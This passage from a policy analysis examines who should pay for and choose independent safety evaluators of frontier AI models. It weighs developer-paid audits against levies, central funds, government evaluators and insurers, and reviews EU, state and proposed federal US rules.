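Limits on redaction would make softened findings easier to notice. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive information and having the evaluator say whether the removals affect its conclusions. Anthropic described its own right in similar terms and then removed most of METR's best evidence, so the wording probably matters less than who applies it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending disagreements to arbitration. An arbitrator both sides trusted could have read METR's full assessment and ruled on each removal. Arbitration would be fairly cheap, only one more person would see the sensitive information, and developers could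 agree to it without a new law.

### The case for letting developers pay

Most of the larger reforms would take years, and there is a serious case for regulating the present system instead of replacing it. Listed companies have paid for their own financial audits for generations. In the United States, a committee of the board hires the auditor, so managers don't choose who checks their figures. American law also bans auditors from doing several kinds of consulting for the companies they audit and requires the lead partner to hand over after five years, and the PCAOB inspects the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that audits seem to improve when the lead auditor has to sign them personally.

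Having clients pay also scales well. Each company pays for its own audit, so no parliament has to increase a budget. If demand for AI evaluations doubles in a year, the added contracts can fund the staff evaluators need.

Expertise also matters in choosing assessors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, which are leading AI developers, use outside assessors. Biosecurity specialists, for example, can notice dangers that AI researchers would miss. Developers know which models are approaching a dangerous threshold, so they can bring in the right people when a test will be most informative. The Forum calls for "sustainable funding models" without saying that developers should pay, but its account of how they match assessors to problems supports leaving developers a large role.

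Developers would still pay for evaluations under a levy. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that AI companies should bear the cost because they create the risks, profit from them and know most about them. Hardly anyone in this debate wants to exempt developers from paying, but people disagree over whether paying should give developers a say in who does the evaluations.

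Comparing AI evaluation to financial audit makes AI evaluation look more reliable than it is. Accountants have detailed common rules, while AI evaluators have few agreed standards. A bankruptcy eventually exposes many bad audits, but if an evaluator wrongly calls a model safe, the error may go unnoticed for years because the model happens to cause no harm. Even in auditing, Congress introduced many of the American safeguards only after Enron's collapse had shown what was missing.

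Another problem is the small number of potential clients. Rules in other industries often treat 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees as a warning level for dependence on one client. If all six companies in the White House accord paid an evaluator equally, each would provide almost 17% of its income, and one of the six, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* recognises this difficulty and suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work. But a higher limit permits more dependence, and other work can create its own conflict of interest, as Accenture's case shows.

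Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission a review when they expect good results, which is a drawback of the flexibility that the Frontier Model Forum values.

As a compromise, an AI developer could pay a fixed rate to an evaluator chosen by someone else, as in Gujarat's current system. This would require a body with the authority to choose evaluators, but no central fund. However, the Gujarat experiment didn't test this arrangement, and the state's later record with it is discouraging.

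### How the alternatives could go wrong

A central fund would replace several powerful customers with one. An evaluator that fell out with the administrator would have almost no other source of work, whereas today it can leave Anthropic and approach OpenAI. The people best qualified to judge the bids would also know most of the bidders. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* itself raises the concern that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and ways of thinking about risk, which could leave the whole field with the same blind spots.

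The paper's answers are sensible but ordinary. It proposes fixed terms for the committee, rules on stepping aside, no seats for companies or evaluators, and a yearly public audit of the fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further with its oversight body. It proposes drawing many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and having several governments appoint and remove them so that no single government could take control. That would make capture harder, but the body would probably take longer to set up.

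A more basic weakness of a voluntary pool is that AI developers could stop contributing to it unless the law required them to pay. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on the company's platforms, has a similar weakness. Meta funds the board through a separate trust that started with $130 million. The trust employs the members, and Meta can't dismiss them by itself. But the board still relies on Meta to add money, so if the company no longer wanted the board, it could let the trust run out.

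Government evaluators face political pressure instead, from ministers who want a developer's investment or have quarrelled with its chief executive. A regulator that answers to one minister is more exposed to this pressure than one whose head has a fixed term.

Hiring is the other difficulty. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the British institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has substantially less. Public salary limits make it hard for governments to compete with AI companies for specialists. The paper suggests training academic researchers to fill some of the gap. It also gives the salary limits as a reason for a non-profit overseer, which could pay more than a government department and still have the government's authority.

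Insurers are an appealing alternative because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers them natural customers for audits. But insurers mainly care about losses they would have to cover. They have little reason to pay for research on catastrophes too large for any policy to cover, which are the kind METR studies.

### What the law requires now

In Europe, the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external ...", but only so far as they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, though it gives a company a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* noted in January that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. Under this system the developer appoints the evaluator, so it presumably also pays the evaluator and can choose another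 next time.

Illinois has gone furthest among American states. Starting in 2028, SB 315 requires yearly audits of whether large developers comply with the law. The auditor must be competent and "financially independent" of the developer. That phrase can't rule out every fee, because the developer hires the auditor and the auditor has to be paid. It might mean only that the auditor owns no shares in the developer and has other clients. The developer can change auditors each year, so the law doesn't protect a strict auditor from being replaced.

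California and Connecticut have started by licensing evaluators. California's SB 813 lets a state agency approve verification organisations that show expertise and independence, but no developer has to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved organisations, and a company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. That could attract companies, but it also gives them a reason to choose the approved organisation most likely to pass them.

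### Proposals in Congress

Advocacy groups have asked Congress for something stronger. In a letter to the Senate in September, ARI (2026), or Americans for Responsible Innovation, and its co-signatories wrote that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. They want audits that are both mandatory and independent. Members of Congress have since put forward three major bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. None has become law. Anthropic has also circulated a draft of its own. The proposals differ a good deal on who would control the evaluator:

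- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The government would therefore choose the evaluators, employ them and decide whether to remove them.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on verification organisations. In the version that its sponsors introduced in July, the Commerce Department would license them and very large developers would undergo an assessment every six months.
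- The MONITOR Act would also use verification organisations, and developers would need official approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Anthropic's draft would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to end evaluators' dependence on developers. It would also give companies a reason to cooperate, since its sponsors' outline includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft has only one Republican backer, but its main weakness is timing. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, and leading developers release a new model about every two months, so each could release about nine more before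 then.

It is still unclear who would pick and pay the evaluator for each assessment under the other two bills. Neither the comparison by Hashim and colleagues nor the summary of the original FRONTIER Act in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) specifies this. If the developer picks and pays, it could still shop among the federally licensed organisations. Giving the choice of evaluator to the Commerce Department would change the bills' effect on independence more than adding licensing conditions would.

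Anthropic's draft bill changes the present system least. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. A ban on payment by results is worth having, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different evaluator next year. One useful provision would require an evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, so the developer couldn't keep the finding to itself. But the risk would have to be enormous, and an evaluator could avoid a confrontation by describing it as serious but not imminent.

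*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's draft bill as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Developers will choose auditors long before Congress settles any of this. On 3 December, the six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). *Frontier AI Auditing* had expressed hope for progress by the end of 2026 away from auditors who depend on the companies they audit. But the companies have less than a month to find auditors and agree terms, which favours firms they already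 know.
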